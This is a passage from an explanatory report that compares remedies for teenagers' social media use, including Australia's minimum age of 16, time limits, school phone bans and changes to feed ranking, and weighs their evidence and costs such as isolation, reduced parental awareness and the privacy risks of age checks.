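The months-long experiment by Stray and colleagues found no average effect on adults' wellbeing. It did not cover short-video apps or anyone under 18, so whether the remedy it tested would help teenagers is unknown.

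### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Acts on | Effect on behaviour | Effect on mental health | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of 16 | Access | Accounts 52% to 42%, use 86% to 82% | None visible after three months | Weak so far: no comparison group, patchy enforcement |
| Limit a teenager can dismiss | Time | About 1.5 minutes a day less on TikTok | Not reported | Weak: a company test known from leaked documents |
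| Limit a person chooses or agrees to | Time | 16% less use among adults | Modest benefit over a few weeks | Fair: randomised trials, but few teenagers |
| Limit only a parent can lift | Time | Unknown | Unknown | None yet for social media feeds |
| School phone ban | Place | Less use at school, somewhat better grades | Mixed | Good for grades, conflicting for mental health |
| New ranking objective | Ranking | Small changes in use | No clear average effect in adults | Fair for adults, none for teenagers |

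Changing how recommender systems rank content is the remedy closest to the suspected cause, but there is no direct evidence from young people on whether it helps. School phone bans have the best evidence of a benefit, though the benefit is mostly to learning.

### What the remedies cost

Some Australian children told eSafety that they had missed group chats about sport and homework, lost track of the news or felt more isolated. Before the law, one had worried about how to swap shifts at work, which staff arranged on Snapchat. Only a small proportion of children reported such problems, but most had kept their access, so stricter enforcement would probably lead to more complaints. Teenagers with few friends nearby may lose the most, including those with eating disorders who find recovery videos useful. Limits that exempt messages avoid some of these problems.

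Parents may also know less about their children's social media use. Among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23% to 33% after the law. A girl who is not supposed to be on Instagram may hesitate to tell her mother that a stranger has threatened her there.

Age checks put adults' privacy at risk as well as teenagers'. A company may estimate age from a selfie or from behaviour, but people it misjudges often have to prove their age with a document. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers had attacked a contractor and may have obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. If a company deletes such images after each check, hackers can steal far fewer of them.
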